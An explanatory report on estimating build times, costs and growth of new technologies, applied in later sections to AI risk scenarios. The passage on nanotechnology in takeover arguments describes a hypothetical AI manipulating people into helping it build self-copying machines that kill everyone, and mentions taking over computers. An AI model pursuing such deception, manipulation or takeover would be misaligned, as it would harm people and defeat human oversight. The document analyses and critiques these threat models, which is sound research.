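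Concentrating solar plants were made of small parts, but the smallest useful unit was a whole power station. Engineers had to finish the mirrors, pipes and turbine before they could learn how well the design worked. The plants also need strong, direct sunlight, which rules out much of the world. Ordinary solar panels became so cheap that they took most of the remaining market. The IEA was too optimistic about concentrating solar and too pessimistic about panels, which is further evidence against a simple bias.

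Expert systems are an even harder test. They were almost free to copy and many suppliers competed, but most of the early commercial ones fell out of use, largely because each had to be adapted to and maintained at the company using it. A solar panel, by contrast, feeds into an existing grid, and a nurse can give a new vaccine in an existing clinic. Cheap, repeatable production led to wide use only when the product also needed little work at each site. Solar power is gradually losing this advantage, because a grid with a large share of solar needs batteries, new power lines or customers who can move their demand to midday.

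## How can build times, costs and growth rates be estimated in advance?

Forecasters have three main ways to make rough estimates of build times, costs and growth rates from past projects and products. In reference-class forecasting, they correct a plan's cost and build time using the results of similar projects. They use learning curves to estimate how unit cost falls as output grows, and growth arithmetic to estimate how long a technology needs to go from one unit to a large share of its market.

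All three methods work reasonably well for familiar technologies. For a new one, the forecaster must first decide what it resembles, and this choice can change the estimate more than anything in the formulas.

### Correcting a plan with the results of similar projects

Planners usually add up the cost and time of each task, which leaves out problems they can't foresee. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster ignores the tasks and asks how similar plans turned out. The first step is to collect finished projects of the same kind and divide each one's actual cost by its planned cost. The corrected budget is then:

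budget = planned cost × the ratio that a chosen share of past projects stayed within

Suppose ten past plants had ratios of actual to planned cost of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.0. Five stayed within 1.2 and eight within 1.8. A new plant with a planned cost of $1 billion would therefore need a budget of $1.2 billion for a 50% chance of staying within it, and $1.8 billion for an 80% chance. The same calculation works for build times. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) reports that Britain's Department for Transport was the first to use the method in practice, and that it based its allowance for new roads on 172 finished ones.

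Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and Copenhagen, has the largest collection of project results. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types. The table shows eight of these types.

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
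| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Oil and gas | 116 | 31% | 20% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

These figures probably understate overruns. The researchers removed inflation and measured each overrun from the final decision to invest, by which time planners had often raised their first estimates. Organisations that keep and share good records probably also manage projects better than most.

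An average overrun can be a poor guide to a single project. In strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, Flyvbjerg and a co-author report that IT projects went over budget by 73% on average, but the 18% with overruns above 50% went over by an average of 447%. Those projects account for the whole 73%, so the other four-fifths must have come in about 10% under budget on average. Adding 73% to every IT budget would be too much for most projects and far too little for the worst ones.

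Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that solar farms do well because builders repeat one small, standard unit, while most nuclear plants are made to order. They put solar, wind, power lines and pipelines in a "modular" group and compared it with everything else. When a given ratio of actual to estimated cost doubles, the share of projects above it falls to about a sixth in the modular group, but only to half in the other group. The second group has so many extreme overruns that its average may never stabilize, however many projects the researchers add.

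The explanation is plausible, but the test is weaker than it looks because the researchers had no independent measure of modularity, and the four types in the modular group are also the four with the smallest overruns. The 2% figure for solar is one project out of 41. A separate Boston University study also found that nuclear plants were the riskiest energy projects and solar farms the least risky. It found that the average energy project cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer, according to CleanTechnica (2025).

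Overrun data don't show why projects run late. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) models a nuclear plant that finishes 26 months late. In the model, late supplies account for about nine months of the delay, slow work on site for about eight, and redoing faulty work for about another eight. A company that built most of its plant in a factory might avoid much of the slow site work, but it would still depend on its suppliers.

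### How costs fall with experience

In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. The general formula is:

cost of unit *x* = *a* × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the number built so far, and *b* measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the saving per doubling is 1 − 2^(−*b*), or 20% if *b* is 0.32. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how much cheaper the magnets and lasers for fusion plants might become.

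| Saving per doubling | Cost of 8th unit | Cost of 1,024th unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% of the first | 60% of the first |
| 20% | 51% of the first | 11% of the first |

An alternative rule is that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of output. The two rules agree as long as production grows steadily. If total output doubles every two years and each doubling saves 20%, costs fall by about 11% a year. But if total output then takes ten years to double, the learning curve predicts a fall of only 2% a year, while the time rule still predicts 11%. After 20 years of this slower growth, costs would be 64% of their starting level under the learning curve and 11% under the time rule.

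Past data rarely show whether costs fall with time (the time rule) or with cumulative production (the learning curve), because production of most successful products grew steadily. For solar power, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* forecasts a cost of $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 with the time rule and $12–15 with the learning curve.

### How wrong cost forecasts become

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the time rule on 53 technologies. They repeatedly took a few years of old data, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is about:

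*s* × √(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

Here *s* is the usual yearly scatter around the trend, *h* is the number of years ahead being forecast, and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to measure the trend. The first term under the root represents random shocks that accumulate. The second represents the error in measuring the trend, which matters more in longer forecasts. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, which makes forecast errors larger.

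Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to forecast the price of solar panels after 2013. The table uses their full formula, which allows for runs of years in which prices change unusually fast or slowly. The range should contain the actual price about two times in three.

| Years ahead | Middle forecast, as a share of the 2013 price | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 78–105% |
| 5 | 61% | 38–97% |
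| 10 | 37% | 18–76% |
| 20 | 14% | 4–43% |

The ten-year forecast did well. The 2013 price was $0.82 per watt, so the middle forecast for 2023 was about $0.30, or roughly $0.33 in 2020 dollars. The 2026 paper on national renewable costs gives a typical 2023 cost of $0.26, also in 2020 dollars.

However, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. Someone forecasting a new technology doesn't know in advance whether its costs will fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test of the learning curve on 51 products, but the test used actual later production, which a real forecaster would also have to guess. Even after assuming future production, Way and colleagues give a 95% range of roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour for solar power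 in 2050.

### Why some products learn slowly

*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) explains why some technologies get cheaper faster with experience than others by how complex their designs are and how much each buyer needs them customised. In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested judging complexity by whether changing one part forces changes in the others. A phone can take a larger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart unless engineers redesign the rest.

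Complexity slows learning because engineers can't predict every interaction and have to build the whole thing to find the faults. Customisation also slows it, because a lesson from one site may not apply at another. A solar panel looks much the same in India and Switzerland, while the design of a plant that burns crop waste depends on the crop.

Being simple to make does not guarantee that a product's cost will keep falling. Schmidt pointed out that making a solar panel takes hundreds of steps, each of which could be made cheaper. Making a stone axe takes about five, so its maker soon runs out of improvements.

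*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) found that later nuclear plants in the United States cost more than the first of their kind. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, that had little to do with the standard reactor equipment.

Different components of a technology's cost can fall at different rates. Since 1990, the cost of solar panels and the cost of installing them have both fallen by about 12% a year. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by 4% a year, but *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* finds no fall in the other costs of a wind farm, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. If this continues, wind power will never cost less than about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap the turbines become. A single learning curve fitted to the total cost would not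 show this floor. The paper tests the result by forecasting the most recent data from the earlier data, and the forecasts were statistically consistent with the actual costs.

### From the first unit to a large share

The number of doublings between a first unit and a target is log₂(target ÷ first unit). Supplying 1% of the world's electricity would take about 31 one-gigawatt plants, which is five doublings from the first plant. Reaching the same target from a one-megawatt unit takes 15 doublings, but small units are usually much quicker to build.

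Build time limits how fast the doublings can come. Suppose every plant takes *T* years to build and the number in operation doubles every *D* years. The plants that will be running *T* years from now are all either running or under construction today. This means that, for each running plant, builders must have this many under construction:

2^(*T*/*D*) − 1

If investors will pay for only one new plant per running plant, the industry can double only once per build time (*D* = *T*). Slow construction would therefore hold back fusion even after a first plant worked.

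Growth also slows as a market fills. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes the usual S-shaped curve, in which yearly growth is *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*C*). *N* is the number in use, *C* is the ceiling and *r* is the early growth rate. When *N* is 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of *r*, so early sales are almost no help in estimating the ceiling.

In 2009 Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who worked for the oil company Shell, proposed two "laws" in the journal *Nature*, based on how energy technologies had spread in the twentieth century. The first was that a successful new technology grows about tenfold per decade, or 26% a year, until it supplies roughly 1% of the world's energy. The second was that growth then slows and becomes roughly linear, until the technology settles at its final market share. A plausible cause of the second law is that owners replace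 only 2–4% of large energy plants each year.

Wind power has roughly followed the first law, growing by 23% a year for 30 years. Solar power has grown faster than the law predicts, averaging 44% a year over the same period, according to Way and colleagues. That rate multiplies output by about 56,000, whereas growth of 26% a year would have multiplied it by about 1,000.

Solar also broke the second law, at least for a while. It reached about 1% of the world's energy around 2020. Linear growth from then on would have kept yearly additions near their 2020 level, but by 2025 they were about five times as high. Growth has to slow eventually, because at recent rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036.

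The laws therefore work better as a description of large power stations than as a limit on how fast any technology can grow. They also cover only technologies that succeeded, so they can't show whether a new one will get past its first few plants.

### Three methods and one invented plant

Suppose a company plans a plant that makes jet fuel from air, water and electricity. Construction starts in 2026, takes four years and costs $1 billion. Half the money pays for factory-made reactors and half for work on site. A plant must cost no more than $400 million to compete with ordinary fuel. Supplying 10% of the market would take 256 plants, which is eight doublings from the first plant.

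The table compares the plant with three kinds of project. In the first column, the plant resembles a solar farm, opening on time and falling in total cost by 20% per doubling. In the second, it has the average overruns from the Boston University study, and only the reactors get cheaper. In the third, it resembles a nuclear plant and never gets cheaper. It also takes 65% longer to build than planned, which is the average for nuclear plants in Flyvbjerg's 2023 book, as quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. In all three columns, investors pay for one new plant for each running plant.

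| | Like a solar farm | Like an average energy project | Like a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of first plant | $1.01 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| First plant opens | 2030 | 2032 | 2032 |
| Cost of 256th plant | $170 million | $820 million | $2.2 billion |
| Cost falls to $400 million | At the 18th plant | Never | Never |
| 10% of the market, by growth arithmetic | 2062 | 2080 | 2085 |

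The methods disagree most in the second column. Growth arithmetic gives a date of 2080, but the learning curve shows that the site work alone will always cost $700 million. Without a permanent subsidy, investors would stop buying plants long before 2080, so that date is not a meaningful forecast. Even if the first plant had cost what the company planned, the site work would have cost $500 million, which is still too much.

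In the first column, the learning curve makes the fuel competitive after 17 plants. With a four-year build time, the 18th plant would not open until about 2047, and somebody would first have to pay roughly $2.6 billion more than the first 17 plants were worth.

At Kramer and Haigh's growth rate of 26% a year, output would double every three years, which would bring the 10% date forward to 2054. Investors would then need to have about 1.5 plants under construction for each one in operation. Whether they would build that many depends on how much they trust the design, which none of the formulas can estimate.

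### Making the choice of reference class testable

The plan was the same in all three columns, but the cost of the 256th plant differed by a factor of 13. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in 1949. One event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class is used. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is not really a problem, because a probability is a prediction made from a chosen description of the case, so different descriptions give different predictions. That removes the paradox, but the company still has to choose one cost estimate for its budget.

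*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that choosing a reference class "involves both art and science". The fuel plant can accurately be described as a set of mass-produced modules or as a chemical works, so an enthusiast can choose the first description and a sceptic the second, each after seeing which gives the answer they prefer.

Forecasters can guard against this by writing down the rule for including projects before they look at the overruns. They can also publish the result for every class a reasonable critic might choose, as in the table. If the results are close, the choice of class hardly matters. If they are far apart, forecasters can split the technology into parts and find a separate class for each, such as factory equipment for the reactors and chemical plants for the site work.

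Old data can also help choose between classes. A forecaster can set aside all projects finished after, say, 2015, predict their costs from each candidate class, and see which comes closest. This works only if some of those projects resemble the new technology. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* warns that finding comparable projects with valid data is the hardest part of the method.

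The first plant's cost can then be used to test which comparison fits. Suppose a forecaster thinks the fuel plant is equally likely to behave like a solar farm or a nuclear plant. Flyvbjerg's figures give solar farms a 2.4% chance of a cost overrun above 50%, and nuclear plants a 54.6% chance. If the first fuel plant goes that far over budget, the probability that it belongs with nuclear plants rises from 50% to 96%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 32%, because nearly half of nuclear plants also avoid such a large overrun. One good result is much weaker evidence than one bad result, so the company would need several plants close to budget before it could safely plan on solar-like costs.

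## Do AI risk scenarios assume that new physical technologies can be built quickly?

Some do. In several well-known scenarios, AI systems become much more capable than people and then develop molecular nanotechnology, in one version within a year or two. The writers argue at length that AI could improve quickly, but they rarely estimate how long the experiments, tools and factories would take. Other researchers have estimated how quickly an economy run by AI could double in size using ordinary robots and factories. Their estimates range from about four years to a few days, and the shortest leave out the time needed to get permits and start up the first factories.

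### Nanotechnology in takeover arguments

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with some way to influence the world, such as an internet connection, could easily gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. In his nanotechnology example, the AI orders proteins from commercial suppliers and persuades someone to help turn them into a simple first factory. That factory builds much stronger machines, which copy themselves and kill everyone.

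Yudkowsky calls this plan a lower bound because a superintelligence might find a better one. But if this one would work, people would already have no defence. He also thinks that any AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI could also build nanotechnology, and so would be dangerous itself.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In one part of it, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they describe the technologies in chapter 9 as their best guesses about what is possible near the limits of physics. These include artificial ribosomes, tiny molecular machines and the use of stars as fuel. This is exploratory engineering, so it gives no date by which the technologies could be built.

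The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" after a year or two, in a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Cotra agreed that many disagreements about AI come from different views of how much it would speed up science, infrastructure and manufacturing.

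### The steps of the argument

The argument from superhuman AI to nanotechnology can be written as seven steps:

1. AI systems automate AI research and become much better than human experts. This is mostly thought, though it needs computer chips.
2. An AI designs molecular machines on a computer. This is also thought, provided that its models of chemical reactions are accurate. If they aren't, it needs laboratory measurements.
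3. The AI obtains the first components. This takes existing suppliers and laboratories, and people or robots to do the work.
4. The components work together as a simple factory. Nobody has built one, so this needs at least one physical experiment and probably many.
5. The simple factory makes better machines, and eventually one that can copy itself. Each generation needs its own tools and tests.
6. The machines multiply. This needs raw materials, energy and a very low error rate.
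7. The AI uses the machines to overpower people or to live without them. The machines now have to work outdoors, in conditions that nobody controls.

The argument is weakest at steps 4 and 5. Drexler's 1986 proposal had the same structure, and most of the delay since then has come from inventing the tools to build the first machine.

Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence would need far less evidence than people do. *AGI Ruin* points out that each yes-or-no result can rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 perfectly chosen experiments could identify the right design among a million equally likely ones. Real experiments would fall short of this mathematical limit because they give unclear results and the list may not contain a design that works. Yudkowsky accepts that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be impractical, and concludes that an AI able to build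 it must have learned the necessary skills on other problems.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, an essay on the same question, argues that an AI is unlikely to learn enough from other problems, because most of what it would need to learn is specific to nanomachines. Having to run many unusual experiments would slow the AI down and give people more chances to notice what it was doing.

Yudkowsky also recalls that critics doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, until the AI system AlphaFold 2 largely did so. This is a good reason not to assume that a hard scientific problem needs superhuman intelligence. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a public collection of protein structures that laboratories had measured over about five decades. No similar collection exists for working molecular factories, and creating one would require experiments.

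### titotal's investigation

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examined the example. Yudkowsky had called the final machines "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase titotal could not find in the scientific literature. The closest real research was on mechanosynthesis with diamond-like materials, and the main group working on it was Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration.

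The collaboration had planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis with diamond, assemble complex structures, run the process in parallel, and then build a factory that could copy itself. It expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, everything on the collaboration's publication list was theory or computer modelling. The calculations seemed sound, but titotal described the research as "fairly dead" and doubted that an AI could complete it quickly, partly because accurate simulations of chemical reactions can take days or weeks, even on a supercomputer. A commenter replied that a patient AI could easily wait that long.

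In the 2026 experiments, a tool placed pairs of carbon atoms with 93% success, which shows that the field is still making progress. This is close to the first of the four stages, though on silicon instead of diamond. People achieved it without superhuman AI, so a very capable AI might well have done it sooner. But the researchers had to find out by experiment which of two similar chemical bonds would break, which supports titotal's doubts about relying on calculation. Nobody has started on the parallel stage or the factory.

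The results are also only indirect evidence about Yudkowsky's example, because the Canadian team used a microscope at close to absolute zero, while his example begins with proteins, which work in water at ordinary temperatures.

### If nanotechnology is only an illustration

Several of titotal's readers replied that the argument never depended on nanotechnology. *AGI Ruin* supports them, since it calls nanotechnology a "concrete example" and its list of dangerous abilities includes manipulating people and taking over enough computers to build a smarter AI. Some routes to catastrophe need no new physical technology, so slower progress in nanotechnology would not delay them.

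Other readers answered that people should still become somewhat less confident when a favourite mechanism turns out not to work. One compared this to a passenger who insists a ship's boilers will explode. When an engineer shows the boilers are sound, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbank instead. The passenger may be right, but the original warning has lost some of its support.

The loss of confidence should depend on how much the mechanism contributed. Suppose someone thinks an AI could take over in any of three independent ways, with a 60% chance that nanotechnology would work and a 10% chance for each of the others. The chance that at least one works is 68%, and it drops to 19% without nanotechnology. If there are instead ten independent ways with a 30% chance each, removing one lowers the total only from 97% to 96%.

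Both calculations treat the routes as independent, which is probably too generous. If Yudkowsky underestimated the engineering in one example, similar mistakes may affect other examples that need new machines. But the evidence mostly counts against building nanotechnology quickly, and nobody has shown that it is impossible, so the evidence should lower confidence in sudden takeover more than in eventual takeover.

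### Epoch AI's proposal

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, thinks this debate has focused on how capable AI will become and neglected how hard particular technologies are to build. It considers very rapid improvement in AI "quite plausible" once AI automates AI research. It is less sure that a shortage of skilled workers is the main obstacle to technologies such as nanotechnology.

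Its July 2026 essay proposes a three-step method. Researchers choose one technology and define it exactly. They state their assumptions about AI, for example that each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on a single high-end chip. They then estimate how long those AIs would take, or what resources they would need, and repeat the estimate with different assumptions.

Suppose a project would take people 20 years, with 15 spent on design and five spent waiting for experiments and equipment. AIs that think 100 times as fast would cut the design work to about two months, but the project would still take just over five years. If they also cut the waiting to a tenth, they would finish in about eight months. Whether Cotra's "year or two" is reasonable therefore depends heavily on how many experiments AIs could avoid or run at the same time. Running more at once would require building more instruments.

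One of the three objections Epoch AI answers is that people have already done this work. It replies that most of them estimated total economic growth, which is a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive, or drew analogies with fast-breeding animals. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked through the engineering of self-copying space probes, but without detailed assumptions about AI workers. Epoch AI knows of only one public example of the kind of work it wants, Damon Binder's work on energy.

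Another objection is that the future is too uncertain to predict. In response, Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on space rockets, which the National Research Council also mentioned, and Arthur C. Clarke's description of communications satellites about 19 years in advance. It acknowledges that it chose successful predictions. Tsiolkovsky's example supports using exploratory engineering to judge what is possible, but it also shows that building a technology can take a long time, since no rocket reached space for another four decades.

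The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI replies that researchers can model a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter AIs could too. But if they would need 50 years, a smarter system might still find a shortcut, though anyone arguing this would have to explain what extra ability makes the difference.

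### Would better design be enough?

Drexler is more optimistic than titotal about AI's effect on nanotechnology, but expects a longer path than Cotra. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler recalls proposing in 1981 that designed proteins could be the first molecular machines. Protein design then proved very difficult for 40 years. Drexler argues that AlphaFold and newer AI programs that design proteins have removed this obstacle.

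He still writes that the chain of developments "remains long", running from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the main limit at each stage, with AI setting the pace. His wider argument about AI does not depend on nanotechnology, because he thinks advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects.

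Richard Jones, in Soft Machines, doubts that AI would help if the basic design is mistaken. He and Drexler are closer on the first stage than they appear, because Drexler's first machines would be proteins, which already work in the warm, wet conditions that Jones emphasises. They disagree about whether later generations can become stiff, dry machinery. An AI that designs better proteins makes the early stages easier but does not show whether the later ones are possible.

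### How fast could robots and factories multiply?

An AI might not need nanotechnology to become independent of people, because it could use robots to build factories that make more robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates how fast such growth could be in a series of articles that assume AI can do all the work people do.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder starts from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He adds the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, then assumes that robots and computers replace human workers. A $30,000 humanoid robot could do work worth about $260,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. If this economy reinvested everything it made, it could double in about a year with today's production methods.

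The economy's doubling time in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) depends most on full automation. Today, more factories are of little use without workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. The exact price of robots matters less. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise from about 15 months to just over two years at today's factory hours. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

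Binder's calculation includes mining. Poorer ores might double or triple the equipment needed to produce copper and several other metals, but mining is such a small part of the economy that this adds only about a week to each doubling of the economy. Oil would slow growth more, because cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. The calculation assumes the same construction delay for all structures, so a new mine takes no longer to open than a new factory.

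The one-year figure applies to an economy that already makes mostly machines, metals and energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* starts from today's economy, which makes too few of these things to grow that fast. In this model, energy production takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. Robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

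Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives reasons to expect a slow start. Robot production now doubles about every three years on average and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times current output but far below what Binder's model soon requires. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise this limit as demand grows.

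### The effect of delays

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates how fast the economy could grow if it used the best methods from any period since 1947, built cheaper equipment and removed everything that exists only for human workers. Binder's central estimate is that the economy could double every four to eight months. This figure leaves out waiting lists for items such as turbines and transformers, and assumes that AI eliminates all the time spent on regulation.

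The article's simplest model shows how much such omissions matter. If *g* is the growth rate without delays and *L* is the time between paying for new equipment and having it in use, the actual growth rate *r* satisfies:

*r* = *g* × e^(−*rL*)

The table applies this formula to two invented economies.

| Delay before new equipment works | Economy that would otherwise double in a year | Economy that would otherwise double in ten days |
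|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 10 days |
| One month | 13 months | 24 days |
| One year | 19 months | 3.5 months |
| Two years | 24 months | 6 months |

A year spent on permits or construction is an inconvenience to an economy that doubles yearly, but it lengthens the faster economy's doubling time more than tenfold. Estimates of very fast growth are therefore much more sensitive to practical constraints than estimates of slower growth.

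### From years to days

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides AI-driven industrial growth into three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, nanotechnology replaces the robots, because smaller machines can copy themselves faster.

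Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year or less. American factories each year produce about half the value of their equipment, so they could in principle reproduce that equipment in about two years. Better management by AI might make them two to four times as fast. A separate estimate, based on how soon a robot could pay for itself, gives five months. Forethought lengthens that to one or two years because new factories cost more than rented ones and take time to build, then shortens it again because AI would do the planning cheaply.

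After that, the speed of growth depends on the learning curve. Forethought thinks robots would become twice as easy to make after their number had doubled one to five times, which would halve the doubling time. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings of robots needed to halve the doubling time | Time until robots double in less than a week | Growth in the number of robots by then |
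|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | 6 years | 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 billion-fold |

If growth started from a million robots, the last row would require more than 100,000 robots for every person on Earth. Forethought has no reliable learning curve for robots and takes its range from other industries. Its growth calculation also leaves out resource limits, although a rough check suggested that the doubling time could fall below a day before robots filled the planet.

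Its other evidence for such speeds comes from animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These rates show that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but animals can reproduce without making steel or computer chips. Epoch AI considers the comparison weak evidence on its own, because the estimated speed depends so much on which animal the forecaster picks.

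### Binder's solar calculation

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* considers a design instead of the animals. Binder found that electricity would limit the growth of an economy powered by today's solar panels, because they take about a year to produce the energy used to make them. Panels designed for rapid growth could be much lighter, since an economy that doubles every few weeks does not need panels that last 25 years.

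Binder's panel is a thin plastic film that rolls out over the ground and lasts one year. In a sunny place it would produce an average of 40 watts per square metre, day and night, or about 3.5 megajoules (MJ) a day. Making a square metre of film would take 4.1 MJ, so the film alone would generate as much energy as was used to make it in just over a day. The complete system would take longer because it also needs wires, converters, pylons and batteries.

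| Distance to the user | Energy to make the panel, per watt supplied (MJ) | Electrical equipment (MJ) | Storage (MJ) | Days to repay the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 km | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 10.4 |
| 3,000 km | 0.20 | 2.06 | 0.19 | 28.4 |

Distance affects the result most, because long power lines need a lot of aluminium and steel. Binder then adds the energy and time needed to build the factories, which raises the doubling time for the 1,000-kilometre system from about nine days to 16. The doubling time stays between about ten days and a month across the designs, even with delays of up to 12 days at each link in the supply chain.

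The calculation accounts for the energy used in mining and for limits on materials. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would be enough for the system to supply around 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's current power use. Seawater could provide more iodine, and Binder thinks other designs could avoid caesium.

Neither article estimates how long it would take today's industry to develop the new panels and open the first factories. Binder allows for decades of engineering advances, while Part 2 starts from today's economy but models growth with today's methods. Nobody yet makes this type of panel on a large scale. The batteries need a catalyst that works for a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. The ten-day figure covers only energy, and Binder thinks that robots and chips, which need longer supply chains, could plausibly grow more slowly.

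### Which delays the estimates include

| Estimate | Time to double | Mining | Permits | First factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, today's methods | About a year | Yes, with rising costs | Only as a longer construction delay | No |
| Binder, starting from today | About four years for energy, then two | At today's costs | Only as a longer construction delay | Partly |
| Binder, best existing methods | Four to eight months | Not recalculated for poorer ores | No | No |
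| Binder, light solar panels | Ten days to a month, for energy | Yes | No | Only once rapid growth has begun |
| Forethought | A year or less at first, later days or weeks | No | No | Roughly |

Binder does not expect permits to stop the growth, because a country or US state that refused robots would see its neighbours become rich and powerful, so some government would eventually allow them. Binder also argues that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Someone who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that the analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

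Binder's reply about delays is reasonable if the question is whether an AI-run economy would ever become enormous. But it does not support a scenario that allows only a year or two, because in Binder's model the first doubling of energy production alone would take about four years. People would also see the mines, power lines and robot factories being built during that time.

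## Can chips, power and data centres be built as fast as AI forecasts require?

So far, chips, power and data centres have been built fast enough. By late 2026 the world had roughly as much AI computing power as *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumed it would have. Electricity supply is the slowest part to expand, and a company that reserves a new gas turbine may wait until 2031 for it.

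The fastest scenarios also depend on a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and so produce AI systems that are better at research, without much new hardware. Researchers disagree about how far this could go before the AI systems ran short of computing power for experiments.

### From the chip factory to the power station

AI chips are made by printing circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's AI chips. It also joins each processor to stacks of very fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. Other companies build the packaged chips into servers and install them in data centres, which need cooling, transformers and a lot of electricity.

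Chip factories take years to build, but AI chips have so far needed only a small share of their output. *Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025), the computing-power supplement to *AI 2027*, estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. AI companies can therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. Packaging and memory have much less spare capacity. AI chips already use most of the packaging capacity, which TSMC planned to expand by about 60% a year through 2026, and the largest memory maker expected demand to grow at a similar rate.

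The next table shows lead times for buildings and power. The turbine figures come from Penrod (2026), *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, and Martucci (2026), *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. The data-centre figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the older figures come from its 2024 study of what might limit AI training, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*

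| Item | Lead time | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Very large AI data centre | Under two years | November 2026 |
| Electrical transformer | Up to two years | 2024 |
| Gas turbine from Siemens Energy | Three years or more | August 2026 |
| Gas turbine from GE Vernova | About five years | July 2026 |
| Connection of a new power station to the US grid | About five years | 2024 |
| New transmission line | About ten years | 2024 |

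Transmission lines take the longest to build, but a data centre can do without a new one by generating its own electricity or using a site with spare grid capacity. A company that wants to generate its own power from gas waits longest for the turbine.

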